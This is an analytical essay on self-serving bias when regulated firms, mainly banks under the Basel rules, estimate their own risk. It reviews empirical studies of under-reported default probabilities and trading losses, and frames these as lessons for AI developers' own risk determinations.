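# What Happens When Regulated Firms Judge Their Own Risk, and What It Predicts About AI Developers

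## How firms come to judge their own risk, and how bias is detected

A self-assessment is a firm's own estimate of the risk of its business or product, used to determine which rules or safeguards apply to the firm. Large banks estimate how likely their borrowers are to default, and those estimates determine the capital requirement, the minimum share of a bank's assets that its owners must fund with their own money. Carmakers run most of the emissions tests on new American cars in their own facilities, while the Environmental Protection Agency audits the data and retests some of the vehicles. Developers of advanced AI systems publish policies under which their own findings about a model determine which safeguards it needs. The formal conclusion of a self-assessment, such as that a model falls below some level of danger, is called a risk determination.

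In most of these cases, a low estimate saves the firm money or time. Researchers have spent decades checking whether this makes firms' estimates too low, mostly in older industries, which have long enough records to check. AI developers have made few risk determinations so far, and there has been little time to compare them with what happened, so much of the evidence on how far to trust those determinations currently comes from the older industries.

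### Why regulators let firms assess themselves

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, explain when a single rule for all firms works badly. A rule that prescribes particular equipment suits an industry whose plants are similar and change slowly. A limit on the resulting harm suits cases where the government can measure the harm cheaply. Where plants differ and the harm is hard to measure, neither works well, and it may be better to make each firm analyse its own hazards and plan against them, since the firm knows its processes best.

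American inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to find bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to write a plan that lists the hazards at every stage of processing, identifies the points where the plant can control them, and sets a limit for each point. The plant chooses the limits and needs no approval beforehand, though inspectors may read the plan and the records and take their own samples. A 1992 rule on American chemical plants, which followed the 1984 accident at Bhopal in India, works in much the same way.

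Inspection is also expensive. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) points out that an authority need not spend anything on detecting people who report their own harmful acts. Flat rules also treat safe and dangerous activity alike. If every company loan requires the same capital, a loan to a solid borrower ties up as much of the owners' money as a loan to a shaky one that pays more interest, so the bank has a reason to prefer the shaky one. A rule based on the bank's own risk estimates avoids this. *Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2017) notes that banks may well have better estimates than their supervisors, because they need good ones for their own investment decisions.

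A firm that knows more about its risks than its regulator does has no particular reason to share that knowledge. Their interests partly overlap, since a food company that makes its customers ill will not last long, but Leitner and Yilmaz give an example of where they diverge. A bank owes its lenders $1 and holds $1 in cash and other assets worth 30 cents. It can put the cash into a project that returns $2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, so the project loses 20 cents on average. If it fails, the owners owe nothing more and the lenders recover only 30 cents of their dollar. This shifts an expected loss of 42 cents (0.6 × 0.70) from the owners to the lenders, so the owners gain 22 cents on average even though the project loses money. A regulator who counts the lenders' losses would forbid the project, so the owners benefit from any risk model that makes it look sound.

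### Four things a gap can mean

In August 2007 Goldman Sachs suffered several losses in a row of a size that, according to its internal models, should occur once in 10^135 years (recounted in Colliard, 2015, *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*). The models were plainly wrong, but nobody can tell from that number alone whether the modellers made an innocent mistake or somebody preferred a convenient model.

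Even honest errors about risk can lean in a firm's favour. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year and a firm has 20 years of records. The chance that the records contain no such disaster is about 82%, so most firms that rely on their own history will underestimate the risk without meaning to. Colliard makes the general point that small samples lead people to underestimate rare events. The term self-serving bias covers errors that favour the firm whether or not anyone intends them, so finding this bias is not by itself evidence of bad faith.

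Motivated judgment is harder to identify. A person believes their estimate, but would have believed a different one if the incentives had been reversed. Psychologists have studied this effect in the laboratory, and auditors allow for it. Under *ISA 540*, the international auditing standard on accounting estimates, an estimate's uncertainty affects its susceptibility to "unintentional or intentional management bias".

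Firms can also bias a risk estimate by choosing data or methods selectively. For example, an analyst might run three defensible methods and report only the lowest result. Every reported figure is genuine, but omitting the other results biases the assessment. *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026) uses hand-collected data on how banks modelled their trading risk, including their simulation method and the length of the price history. Banks with less capital tended to choose less conservative methods. Those using a less conservative simulation method reported lower risk but had higher actual risk, as one would expect if they chose the method strategically.

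Falsification means the input itself is false. The standard example is the defeat device, software that cleans up a car's exhaust during an emissions test and lets it get dirtier on the road.

How well a remedy works can depend on whether banks' models are wrong through honest error or strategic choice. Regulators often respond to doubtful bank models with a leverage ratio, a floor on capital that ignores the models. This may help against honest error, but Colliard finds that it can backfire when banks choose their models strategically. The floor binds the safest banks, which then lend less, and interest rates rise. Riskier banks, whose requirements already exceed the floor, then earn more on each extra loan and so gain more from an optimistic model. This result is theoretical and doesn't establish how large the effect would be in practice.

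### An illustrative model of reporting

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A firm knows its true risk, t, and reports r. Each unit of reported risk costs the firm k, say in extra capital or safeguards. A gap between the true and reported risk brings an expected penalty of (L/2)(t − r)², where L stands for whatever makes a gap costly. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) uses the squared gap as an example of such a cost, and lists random audits with penalties, the effort of doctoring the figures, and people's dislike of lying among the sources.

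The firm picks r to minimise kr + (L/2)(t − r)². Raising the report slightly costs k per unit and saves L(t − r) in expected penalty, and the firm stops where the two are equal:

r = t − k/L

With k = 1 and L = 4, the firm under-reports by 0.25. This gap doubles if the cost of candour (k) doubles, and halves if the penalty (L) doubles.

A regulator who knew k and L could add 0.25 back to every report. In Kartik's model, the person receiving the reports similarly expects exaggeration and discounts for it, so a sender who told the truth would be underrated. The correction fails when firms differ in ways the regulator cannot see. A scrupulous firm with L = 40 under-reports by only 0.025, so adding 0.25 would overstate its risk and penalize it for being honest.

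Many rules instead set a threshold, a level of risk at which stricter obligations begin. In this case, the firm faces no unit cost but gains B if it reports a risk no higher than the threshold T. A firm whose true risk t is at or below T reports the truth. A firm above T can report honestly and forgo B, or report exactly T and face a penalty of (L/2)(t − T)². It reports T whenever t exceeds T by no more than √(2B/L). With B = 2 and L = 4, that distance is 1 unit. If the threshold is 10, firms with true risks of 10.3 and 10.9 both report 10, while a firm at 11.2 reports 11.2, because the penalty for reporting 10 would be 2.88 and the gain only 2. Reports therefore cluster at 10, and none fall between 10 and 11.

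Heavier penalties are less effective here. Raising L from 4 to 16 cuts the gap in the first version to a quarter, but only halves the distance over which firms misreport to get under a threshold. The regulator can compensate by setting the official threshold below the level it cares about. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) recommends roughly this when falsification is costly enough. If the level that matters is 10 and the official threshold is 9, firms between 9 and 10 will report 9 and pass, as they should. Firms above 10 won't, because the penalty for misreporting by that much would outweigh the benefit of passing. The regulator has to know B and L fairly well to set the threshold correctly.

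Another answer is to reduce the reward for reporting low risk. Colliard shows that, without penalties, the best available capital requirement responds less to the bank's estimate than it would if the supervisor knew the true risk. The version that Colliard (2019) published under the same title adds audits and uses a flatter requirement to save on them. In both versions, the regulator loses some of the benefit of self-assessment, because a flatter requirement treats safe and dangerous banks more alike. Prescott (2004) concludes in *Auditing and Bank Capital Regulation* that supervisors should audit the banks that appear safe most closely, since those hold the least capital.

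The model leaves out at least three important things. The first is that the penalty L depends on somebody eventually learning the true risk t. Colliard observes that, for very large losses, the supervisor learns that a bank's model was too optimistic only when the losses arrive, and by then the bank has failed and cannot be fined. So the penalty may be weakest for the risks that worry regulators most.

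The model also assumes that the firm knows t. Leitner and Yilmaz drop that assumption and let the bank decide how much to learn about it. If the regulator will see everything the bank learns and may use it to forbid an investment, the bank sometimes does better by running only a crude analysis. Closer monitoring then yields less information overall, though in their model this depends on how much the bank gains from knowing.

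Finally, the squared penalty applies equally to reports that are too high and too low. Real penalties fall mostly on reports that are too low, so a firm unsure of its own risk may report above its best guess. Colliard cites studies in which banks' estimates of trading losses before the 2008 crisis were too high, possibly for this reason.

### Five tests for bias

The simplest check is to compare estimates with outcomes. This works well when outcomes are frequent. If a bank names a trading loss it expects to exceed on 1 day in 100, it should exceed that loss two or three times a year, and a supervisor can count how often it does. Loan estimates are much harder to check because they look a year ahead and defaults are scarce. If a bank gives each of 100 borrowers a 1% chance of default and three of them default, that is only weak evidence of an error. Even if the bank were right, three or more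 would default about 8% of the time, assuming defaults are independent. For an event that has never happened, there are no outcomes to count. Where the record is long enough, errors that persistently fall in one direction show that the estimates are biased, but not what the motive was. Auditors routinely apply this test. The Australian standard-setter, the AUASB, includes a retrospective review of earlier accounting estimates in its standard on fraud.

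A second approach compares firms' estimates with each other, so it doesn't require data on outcomes. Several banks often lend jointly to one company, and each files its own estimate of the chance that the company defaults. That chance is a single number, so if the estimates differ, at least one is wrong. Banks may rightly differ, however, in the losses they expect after a default, because they may not be equally good at recovering money, a caution Colliard cites from work on joint loans. Disagreement becomes suspicious when it matches incentives, for example when the banks shortest of capital give the lowest estimates. The comparison cannot detect a bias that all the firms share.

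Clustering, the pattern from the threshold model, means that too many reports fall just on the favourable side of a line. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found a sharp drop in the distribution of vehicle emissions results at the legal limit. Inspectors had the discretion there, not carmakers, but the same test can be applied to firms' own reports. A cluster alone is ambiguous, because a firm may really have cut its emissions to get under the limit. But when the state tightened its standards, over half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed at once, and it is unlikely that so many engines improved that quickly. The method also misses bias unrelated to a line. If every firm subtracts 0.25 from its report, the whole distribution shifts and no cluster appears.

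Independent measurements, where they exist, are a more direct way to detect bias. Zinman and Zitzewitz compared the snowfall that ski resorts reported with readings from government weather stations, in work summarised on Dartmouth's *Eric Zitzewitz* (2013) page. The resorts consistently reported more snow, and the gap widened at weekends, particularly at resorts within driving distance of a major city. Resorts' snowier locations could explain a consistent gap, but not why it widened at weekends. The comparison does not show whether anyone meant to exaggerate, since an employee who measures in the deepest drift on a Friday may believe the reading is fair.

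The fifth test, like the weekend result, checks whether estimates move when incentives move. Colliard argues that if banks' bad estimates come from honest mistakes, their choice of model should not respond to the demand for loans or to a change in the capital rules. Behn, Haselmann and Vig used a rule change in Germany to compare loans already under banks' own models with loans whose models still awaited approval. Researchers can also create the change themselves, as in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed how pollution auditors got their work and pay at randomly chosen factories. Random assignment gives the strongest evidence that incentives cause bias. A rule change needs more care because it can alter the real risk as well as the reported risk. A bank that can understate its risk may also take on more of it.

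Evidence of this kind can rule out honest error as the whole explanation, but it cannot distinguish between motivated judgment, selective choice of method and falsification, because all three respond to incentives. To show that someone knew the true figure and reported a different one, investigators need internal records such as unfiled model runs, the source code of the test software, or emails.

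## Banks' own credit-risk models under the Basel rules

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agrees on capital rules that its members then write into national law. Its first agreement, in 1988, sorted banks' assets into a few broad classes with fixed risk weights. Loans to companies had a weight of 100%, and capital had to equal 8% of risk-weighted assets, so a bank needed $8 of its owners' money for every $100 it lent to a company, however risky the company was. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks with approved internal models replace the fixed weight with one based on their own estimates of a borrower's probability of default (PD). Researchers can check these estimates unusually well because banks make them for thousands of companies, some of which default every year.

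### From a PD to a capital requirement

In the simpler version of the model-based approach, the bank estimates only the PD and the regulator supplies the other inputs. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, calculate the capital for a loan to a large company at the median PD in their German data, 0.38%. The regulator's standard values are that the bank loses 45% of the loan if the borrower defaults, and that the loan has two and a half years to run. The calculation has four steps:

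1. Convert the PD into the default rate for a very bad year, so bad that only 1 year in 1,000 should be worse. The conversion assumes that companies tend to get into trouble together. A PD of 0.38% becomes a bad-year default rate of 8.3%.
2. Multiply by the 45% loss, which gives 3.75% of the amount lent. Then subtract the average yearly loss of 0.17%, which banks should cover from interest income and loan-loss provisions. This leaves 3.58%.
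3. Multiply by a maturity factor, here 1.37, because a longer loan gives the borrower more time to deteriorate. The result is 4.9%.
4. Multiply by 1.06, a general scaling factor in Basel II. The result is 5.19%.

The bank therefore needs 5.19 of capital per 100 lent. Since capital is 8% of risk-weighted assets, this corresponds to a risk weight of 65%. As a formula:

K = 1.06 × LGD × m × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) + √R × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD]

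Here K is the capital per unit lent, LGD (loss given default) is the share of the loan lost in a default, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. R, the assumed correlation between borrowers, is 0.12 × (1 + e^(−50 × PD)). It falls from 0.24 for the safest companies towards 0.12 for the riskiest. For a loan of two and a half years, the maturity factor m is 1/(1 − 1.5b), where b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 ln PD)².

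The resulting curve climbs steeply at low PDs and then flattens. Cutting a PD from 1% to 0.5% lowers required capital from 7.8 to 5.9 per 100 lent. The same half-point cut from 2.5% to 2% lowers it only from 10.4 to 9.7. So a given cut in PD saves a bank the most capital when the PD is already low. Low PDs are also the hardest to check, because defaults are rarest there.

### The same company under two rules

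Of the 1,603 German banks in the data, only the 45 that could afford the model-based approach applied to use it, and these made about half of the loans. They had to move all their loan portfolios to the new approach, usually within five years. Supervisors examined the model for each portfolio before they let the bank use it to set capital requirements, and the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. For several years, then, the same bank reported probabilities of default (PDs) both for loans whose capital requirement depended on those estimates and for loans still under the standard rule, where it did not.

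A probability of default (PD) describes the company, not the loan, because loan contracts commonly state that a default on one loan counts as a default on all of them. In a 2022 *Journal of Finance* study, Behn and colleagues could therefore look for companies that borrowed from two banks, one whose required capital depended on the rating and one whose required capital did not. Their data came from the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million, for 2008 to 2012.

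The simple averages already differ in a suspicious way:

| | Loans under internal models | Same banks' loans under the standard rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average reported PD | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Risk weight from the banks' PDs | 49% | 59% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks' estimated probabilities of default (PDs) were accurate in 2008 and slightly too cautious in the next four years where they did not affect capital. Where they did affect capital, the PDs were too low in all five years, through both the recession and the recovery.

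For the same company in the same year, the reported probability of default was 22 to 29% lower when the bank's capital requirement depended on it. At the median, correcting a gap of that size would raise the requirement from 5.19 to between 5.85 and 6.09 per 100 lent. Supervisors are unlikely to have approved the worse models first, because the approved models were slightly better at telling which borrowers would default, even though they underestimated the overall level of risk.

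Behn and colleagues found that interest rates for the same company in the same year were about 1 to 2 percentage points higher on the model-based loans. Banks that believed these borrowers were safer should have charged them less, so the researchers read the higher rates as a sign that the banks knew the true risk. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on PDs, because the register does not record interest rates. The researchers had to work them out from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only 1,677 observations in the same-company comparison. A bank can also price a risk correctly without anyone lying, if its loan officers use information that its modelling team leaves out.

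### How much capital the gap saved

To estimate the total effect, the researchers sorted all the model-based loans into four equal groups by reported probability of default (PD) and compared each group's PDs with its actual defaults. In the group with the lowest PDs, the average PD was 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. The capital figures below apply to the part of each loan not backed by collateral.

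| Reported PD | Actual defaults as a multiple of reported PD | Capital per 100 lent, from reported PDs | Capital per 100 lent, from actual defaults | Extra capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.12% | about 9 | 1.9 | 6.1 | €24.4 billion |
| 0.12–0.39% | 4.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 | €5.7 billion |
| 0.39–1.14% | 2.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 | €3.4 billion |
| Above 1.14% | 1.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 | €1.2 billion |

The extra capital totals €34.7 billion, or 76% of what the banks had to hold against these loans. That percentage is far higher than the 12.5 to 17.5% increase at the median, partly because the safest quarter also contained more than half of the lending by value.

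Sorting loans by reported PD probably exaggerates the pattern. Random errors alone would make the average PD too low in the group with the lowest PDs and too high in the group with the highest. But defaults exceeded reported PDs even in the riskiest quarter, which random errors would not explain. So the €34.7 billion is best treated as a rough estimate of a real shortfall.

### Where the gap grew, shrank or reversed

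Banks with little capital under-reported risk the most. At banks with a capital ratio below 9.9%, estimated probabilities of default (PDs) were well below actual default rates. The gap was smaller at better-capitalised banks, and at those with ratios above 16.7%, PDs were too high. The pattern also appears when banks rate the same company in the same year, with each extra percentage point of capital associated with a PD about 2% higher.

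Under-reporting was greater for safer borrowers, as the concave formula would suggest. When capital depended on them, PD estimates were about 30% lower for companies with below-median PDs and about 12% lower for riskier companies. Under-reporting was smaller at banks that earned much of their income outside lending and so had less to gain from low capital requirements on loans.

Among banks that used internal models, larger banks reported slightly higher probabilities of default for the same company than smaller banks did. This doesn't fit the simple view that the most sophisticated banks exploit the rules best, although large banks may have lowered their capital requirements in other ways.

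The evidence on discretion is mixed as well. In the advanced version of the approach, a bank estimates its loss after a default as well as the PD. Loans under that version had lower risk weights and higher losses than loans under the simpler one, as expected if banks used the extra discretion to save capital. But the gap between PDs and defaults was larger under the advanced version only in 2008. It was about the same in 2009 and larger under the simpler version from 2010 to 2012. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks with more inputs to choose from preferred to understate the ones that are harder to check. They acknowledge that the differences between the two versions mostly lose statistical significance in stricter tests.

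The gap between PDs and actual defaults lay in newly made loans. On loans made in the 12 months after the reform, PDs fell short of actual defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and about 1 point more in 2010, than on loans made in the 12 months before it. Loans under the standard rule show no such difference. The banks do not seem to have lowered the PDs on their existing loans, since the PDs of existing corporate customers did not change significantly when a portfolio moved to the model-based approach.

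A supervisor would easily have noticed a sudden cut to the probabilities of default (PDs) on existing loans. A bank has more discretion when it assesses a new loan, because some inputs, such as the quality of a company's management, are matters of opinion. If the bank leaves out an unfavourable impression, the same model produces a lower PD. The researchers propose this mechanism but have no direct evidence of it.

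After the reform, these banks also increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks under the standard rule, and most strongly to companies with low probabilities of default. The regulators had wanted to steer banks towards safe borrowers, but the banks underestimated risk most on their loans to these companies.

### Explanations other than deliberate under-reporting

A winner's curse could explain a gap concentrated in new loans. Suppose three banks honestly estimate a company's PD at 0.4%, 0.6% and 0.8%, when the true figure is 0.6%. The most optimistic bank makes the best offer and wins the loan, so the register records 0.4%. Each bank's model may be right on average, but the recorded PDs will still be too low. Behn and colleagues cannot rule this out, and their main evidence against it is the interest rates. A bank that won business through honest optimism should have charged less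 than its rivals, not more. But they could calculate only a few interest rates, so some of the gap may well have arisen this way.

The gap came from new loans and not from those already in the portfolio, which fits badly with the idea that banks submitted their most optimistic models for approval first. Banks might instead have favoured models that underestimated the risk of safe companies and overestimated that of risky ones. Such a model could pass a check on its average estimate and still save capital, because required capital rises faster with risk when risk is low. This can be only part of the explanation, since the averages were wrong too.

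Another possibility is that the rules made the models too rigid. Staff could set interest rates freely, but if they overrode the bank's approved model too often, the supervisor might ask for a revision. The researchers doubt that more freedom would have helped, because risk weights matched losses less well in the advanced version, which gave banks more freedom. The PD results are mixed, however, so this evidence is not conclusive.

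The model-based loans defaulted more often than the other loans in both the recession and the recovery. This does not fit one innocent explanation for their higher interest rates, which is that a bank might charge extra for loans that tend to default together in bad times, because they are more dangerous to it than their average default rate suggests. Such loans should have defaulted unusually often in the recession and unusually rarely in the recovery.

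Nobody knows exactly why supervisors let this happen. They may have been captured by the large banks, which gained most from the reform. Or they may have been unable to see the problem, because they examined models one at a time, with few defaults in each, and had no data on interest rates. They may also have tolerated low estimates to encourage banks to adopt the new approach, but regulators' later speeches and reforms suggest that they did not welcome the problem. Behn and colleagues do not claim that anyone committed fraud. They doubt that models built by supervisors would solve the problem, because banks would shift towards loans whose risk those models underestimated.

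### Banks that share a loan

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared banks' estimates of the probability of default (PD) for the same syndicated loans, which are large loans made jointly by several lenders. Fifteen banks reported PDs on these loans to American supervisors between 2010 and 2013. For each loan, they measured how far a bank's PD was from the median of the banks reporting on it. More banks tended to report PDs above the median than below it. One bank averaged 25% below the median and another 69% above it.

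The low estimates tended to come from banks with little capital. A capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with an estimated probability of default (PD) about 0.07 points lower. The pattern also held within individual banks over time, so lasting differences in banks' attitudes to risk cannot fully explain it. Incompetence cannot fully explain it either, because it would produce errors in both directions. Reverse causation would produce the opposite pattern, because reporting low PDs raises a bank's capital ratio. The effect was weaker for publicly traded borrowers, which have more hard information available about them.

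Plosser and Santos found an even stronger link with capital among the banks that arranged the loans. These banks have less choice about taking part, so the result counts against another possible explanation, that poorly capitalised banks joined the loans they felt most optimistic about. The PDs of banks with little capital also explained less of the variation in the interest rates they charged, which suggests that these PDs contained less information.

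Estimates of how much capital this saved differ between versions of the study. The 2014 abstract reports an effect of as much as 33%. In a worked example in the same paper, lowering the probability of default from 1.5% to 0.8% reduces the risk weight from 90% to 75%, which is described as a 20% saving but is nearer 17%. Slides by Plosser and Santos give the figure as "up to 20%". The abstract of the published version, Plosser and Santos (2018), *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, reports an effect in the same direction but gives no total. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size. The comparison also can't show whether the low estimates or the cautious banks' higher ones were wrong.

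The American and German studies differ on which loans' risk banks understate most. In Germany the gap was largest for safe companies, while in the American loans the link between low capital and low PDs was strongest for risky ones. Both sets of researchers explain their result by the concave curve that relates required capital to PD. Behn and colleagues reason that a small cut to a low PD saves the most capital, while Plosser and Santos reason that a risky loan needs a bigger cut to save the same amount. Part of the difference may come from measurement, since the main German comparison is in percentages and the American one is in percentage points. A 20% cut lowers a PD of 0.1% by 0.02 percentage points, but lowers a PD of 5% by a full point. Because the same curve can explain both results, it is weak evidence for either explanation.

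Timing poses a similar puzzle. Some American banks were still in a trial period in which their models did not yet set their capital, and the pattern held for those banks alone. Plosser and Santos argue that these banks were already preparing models that would benefit them later. German banks awaiting approval had the same reason to prepare, but their PDs were not too low, possibly because they expected the supervisor to reject an inaccurate model.

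### Real differences between banks

Banks' risk weights can differ without any bias, because banks hold different assets. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) used data from more than 100 major banks and found that such differences explained most of the variation, as the rules intend. It also compared 32 international banks' ratings of the same borrowers. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky they were. For some outliers, these disagreements could move a capital ratio of 10% by as much as 2 percentage points in either direction, though most banks fell within a narrower range.

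The German models also ranked borrowers well but gave unreliable estimates of the level of risk. In the Basel Committee's comparison, banks disagreed least about companies and most about governments, which seldom default and so provide little data for a model. Honest uncertainty would explain some of that disagreement. Bias may also have contributed, but the comparison did not test whether banks with more to gain from low estimates gave lower ones.

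### Models in stress tests

A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical recession, and supervisors use the result to decide how much capital the bank needs. In the European Union, supervisors write the scenario and banks project their losses with their own models, following a common method. Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018) asked in *Modeling Your Stress Away* whether banks adjusted those models to suit the scenario.

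The models were confidential, so the researchers approximated them from published results. They estimated how each bank's projected losses responded to economic growth, unemployment and inflation in the 2014 test and again in the 2016 test, then calculated what the bank would have lost in the 2016 scenario if it had kept its 2014 model. On average, losses would have been higher by 1.7% of the bank's core capital. For the ten banks that gained most from the changes, the figure was 15%.

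Banks whose losses would have risen most under the new scenario also made the model changes that cut their projected losses most. Some of this correlation could be an artefact, because an error in the estimated 2014 model would affect both quantities. The market reaction is stronger evidence. When the results came out, share prices rose more at banks whose model changes had cut projected losses more, but the cost of insuring those banks' debt against default also rose more. That cost should have fallen if investors had believed the loans were safer. They seem instead to have expected lower capital requirements.

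Overall, the new models were about as accurate as the old ones or slightly more so. The banks whose 2014 models had most underestimated losses tended to raise their estimates. Accuracy improved more at banks with thin capital buffers, possibly because supervisors examined those banks more closely. Niepmann and Stebunovs also cite an earlier study of the 2011 and 2014 tests, in which Philippon and colleagues found no bias in the estimated losses across banks of different sizes and types of owner.

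### What regulators changed

In 2016, the European Central Bank (ECB) began re-examining the internal models of the large banks it supervises. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports that 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks found more than 5,800 faults, about 30% of them serious. Of the investigations into models for lending to consumers and small firms, 67% found at least one serious fault in the estimates of borrowers' probability of default. The ECB expected its corrections to raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the models by 12%, or about €275 billion, and to lower banks' core capital ratios by 0.7 percentage points on average.

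The 12% reflects more than bias in PDs, because the review also covered models of trading losses and of losses when a trading partner fails. Some faults arose because national authorities had read the rules differently or left them unclear. The review's design also skewed the corrections upward, since the ECB stepped in at once where a fault had led to too little capital. Still, years after the banks had won approval for these models, a closer inspection found that the banks needed considerably more capital. The ECB concluded that banks could keep using internal models, but it limited the use of some until the banks fixed the faults.

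The final version of Basel III, the Basel Committee's next agreement, directly narrows banks' discretion. It sets minimum values for the probability of default, specifies more closely how banks must estimate it, and stops them from using internal models to estimate losses after default on some types of loan where defaults are rare. It also adds an output floor, which keeps a bank's total capital requirement at or above a set share of what the standard rule would give.

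Suppose the floor is 70% of the standard requirement and a bank makes only unsecured loans like those in the safest quarter of the German data. The standard rule requires 8 per 100 lent and the bank's model gives 1.9, so the floor raises the requirement to 5.6, close to the 6.1 that actual defaults would imply. But the floor would also require 5.6 from a bank whose loans really were as safe as the model estimates, the same drawback Colliard identified in the leverage ratio. A bank whose model already gives more than the floor can still reduce its required capital by lowering its PDs.

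National governments must adopt these changes before they bind any bank, and the United States was still working on its version in 2026. In March, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies withdrew a disputed 2023 plan and issued three new proposals, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). The new proposals set no deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026).

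In American stress tests, the Federal Reserve calculates the published losses with its own models, which is another way to avoid the problem of self-serving bank models. On 30 September 2026 it voted 6–1 to seek public comment on its models and scenarios every year and to average the results over two years (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Seeking comment on the models will make it easier for outsiders to spot errors in them, but also for banks to work out which loans' risk the models underestimate.

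## Banks' own estimates of trading losses

Large banks also use internal models to set the capital they hold against losses on the securities, currencies and derivatives they trade. These models estimate value-at-risk (VaR), the trading loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a small, stated share of days. Few other self-assessments can be checked as quickly or carry such a definite penalty. Errors in a loan model can take years to emerge, but a bank knows its trading profit or loss every evening, so a supervisor can check VaR within months. The rules also state in advance what happens to a bank whose losses exceed its estimate too often.

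### From VaR to capital

In an example from the World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015), a bank reports a daily value at risk (VaR) of $100 million at 99% confidence. If the model is right, the bank will lose more than $100 million on about 1 trading day in 100. VaR doesn't measure how much more, so the loss on that day could be $101 million or $1 billion.

The capital rules use a 10-day VaR, which banks typically obtain by multiplying the daily figure by the square root of 10. A daily VaR of $100 million becomes a 10-day VaR of $316 million. The rules then apply a multiplier, k, of at least 3, which gives a capital requirement of $949 million. Each dollar the bank takes off its daily VaR saves it about $9.50 of capital.

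The multiplier depends on a back-test, which compares the bank's trading result with its VaR on each of the past 250 or so trading days. A day when the loss exceeds the VaR is called an exceedance, and an accurate model should produce two or three a year. The multipliers below come from slides by Begley and colleagues, whose study of the back-test appears later in this section.

| Exceedances in the past year | Zone | Multiplier k | Capital for a daily VaR of $100 million |
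|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | $949 million |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | $1,075 million |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | $1,107 million |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | $1,154 million |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | $1,186 million |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | $1,217 million |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | $1,265 million |

A bank in the yellow zone must convince its supervisor that the model is sound, and may have to hand over detailed trading data. In the red zone, the supervisor presumes the model is wrong and can make the bank use a harsher standard method.

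The green zone is wide enough to allow for bad luck. If exceedances are independent, a bank with an accurate model has about an 11% chance of five or more in a year, but only about a 0.03% chance of ten or more. The same allowance also protects banks that moderately under-report their risk. If trading results follow a normal distribution, a bank that reports a VaR 10% below the true one should expect about 4.5 exceedances a year and has a slightly better than even chance of staying in the green zone.

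A bank that understates its estimated losses by 20% should expect about eight exceedances, which raise its multiplier to 3.75. Since 80% of 3.75 is 3, it then needs only as much capital as an honest bank, and it needs less until the exceedances accumulate. If the back-test deters under-reporting of this size, it must do so mainly through the supervisor's scrutiny.

### Banks short of capital

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether banks under-report VaR when capital is scarce. They searched the public filings of large American, Canadian and European banks and found 16 commercial banks that disclosed enough about their 99% VaR and exceedances, giving 497 quarterly observations between 2002 and 2013. They compared each bank's ratio of equity to assets at the start of a quarter with its exceedances during that quarter.

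Counting exceedances has an advantage over looking at losses, which also depend on how much risk a bank takes. A bank short of capital may gamble more, but an accurate VaR would rise with the gamble, and losses would still exceed it on 1 day in 100. More exceedances than that mean the estimate was too low, however much risk the bank was taking.

Banks' estimates of their trading losses were too cautious in calm years and far too low in the financial crisis. One would expect 0.63 exceedances, or days when losses exceed the estimate, in a quarter of 63 trading days. Banks averaged 0.09 a quarter in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013. UBS had 25 in a single quarter. The models look accurate only when the three periods are combined, which gives an average of 0.54.

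Banks averaged 1.17 exceedances in the quarter after their equity was lowest relative to their own averages, compared with 0.15 after it was highest. The link remained after Begley and colleagues controlled for lasting differences between banks and events that affected all banks in the same quarter. A one-standard-deviation fall in equity was associated with about 1.2 more exceedances. Under simplifying assumptions, they estimate that this corresponds to a VaR about 20% too low, which would cut the capital requirement for trading by a fifth. In 2008 that requirement averaged 4.1% of banks' Tier 1 capital, the main regulatory measure of their owners' funds. A fifth of it was therefore less than 1% of Tier 1 capital at the average bank, and nearly 3% at the bank where the requirement was largest relative to Tier 1 capital.

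The link was stronger at banks with large trading businesses, which had more to save. It was also stronger after a bank's share price fell by at least 5%, when selling new shares would have been unattractive.

Much of this could have an innocent explanation, which is that some banks were unprepared for the crisis, so their models failed and their equity fell at the same time. Begley and colleagues reply that large banks update their models often, so an outdated model should not remain in use for long. The result held when they left out 2007, the year markets changed most abruptly, and when they controlled for a bank's recent exceedances. But when they left out the whole crisis, from mid-2007 to the end of 2009, and kept the same controls for banks and quarters, the link was too weak to distinguish from zero.

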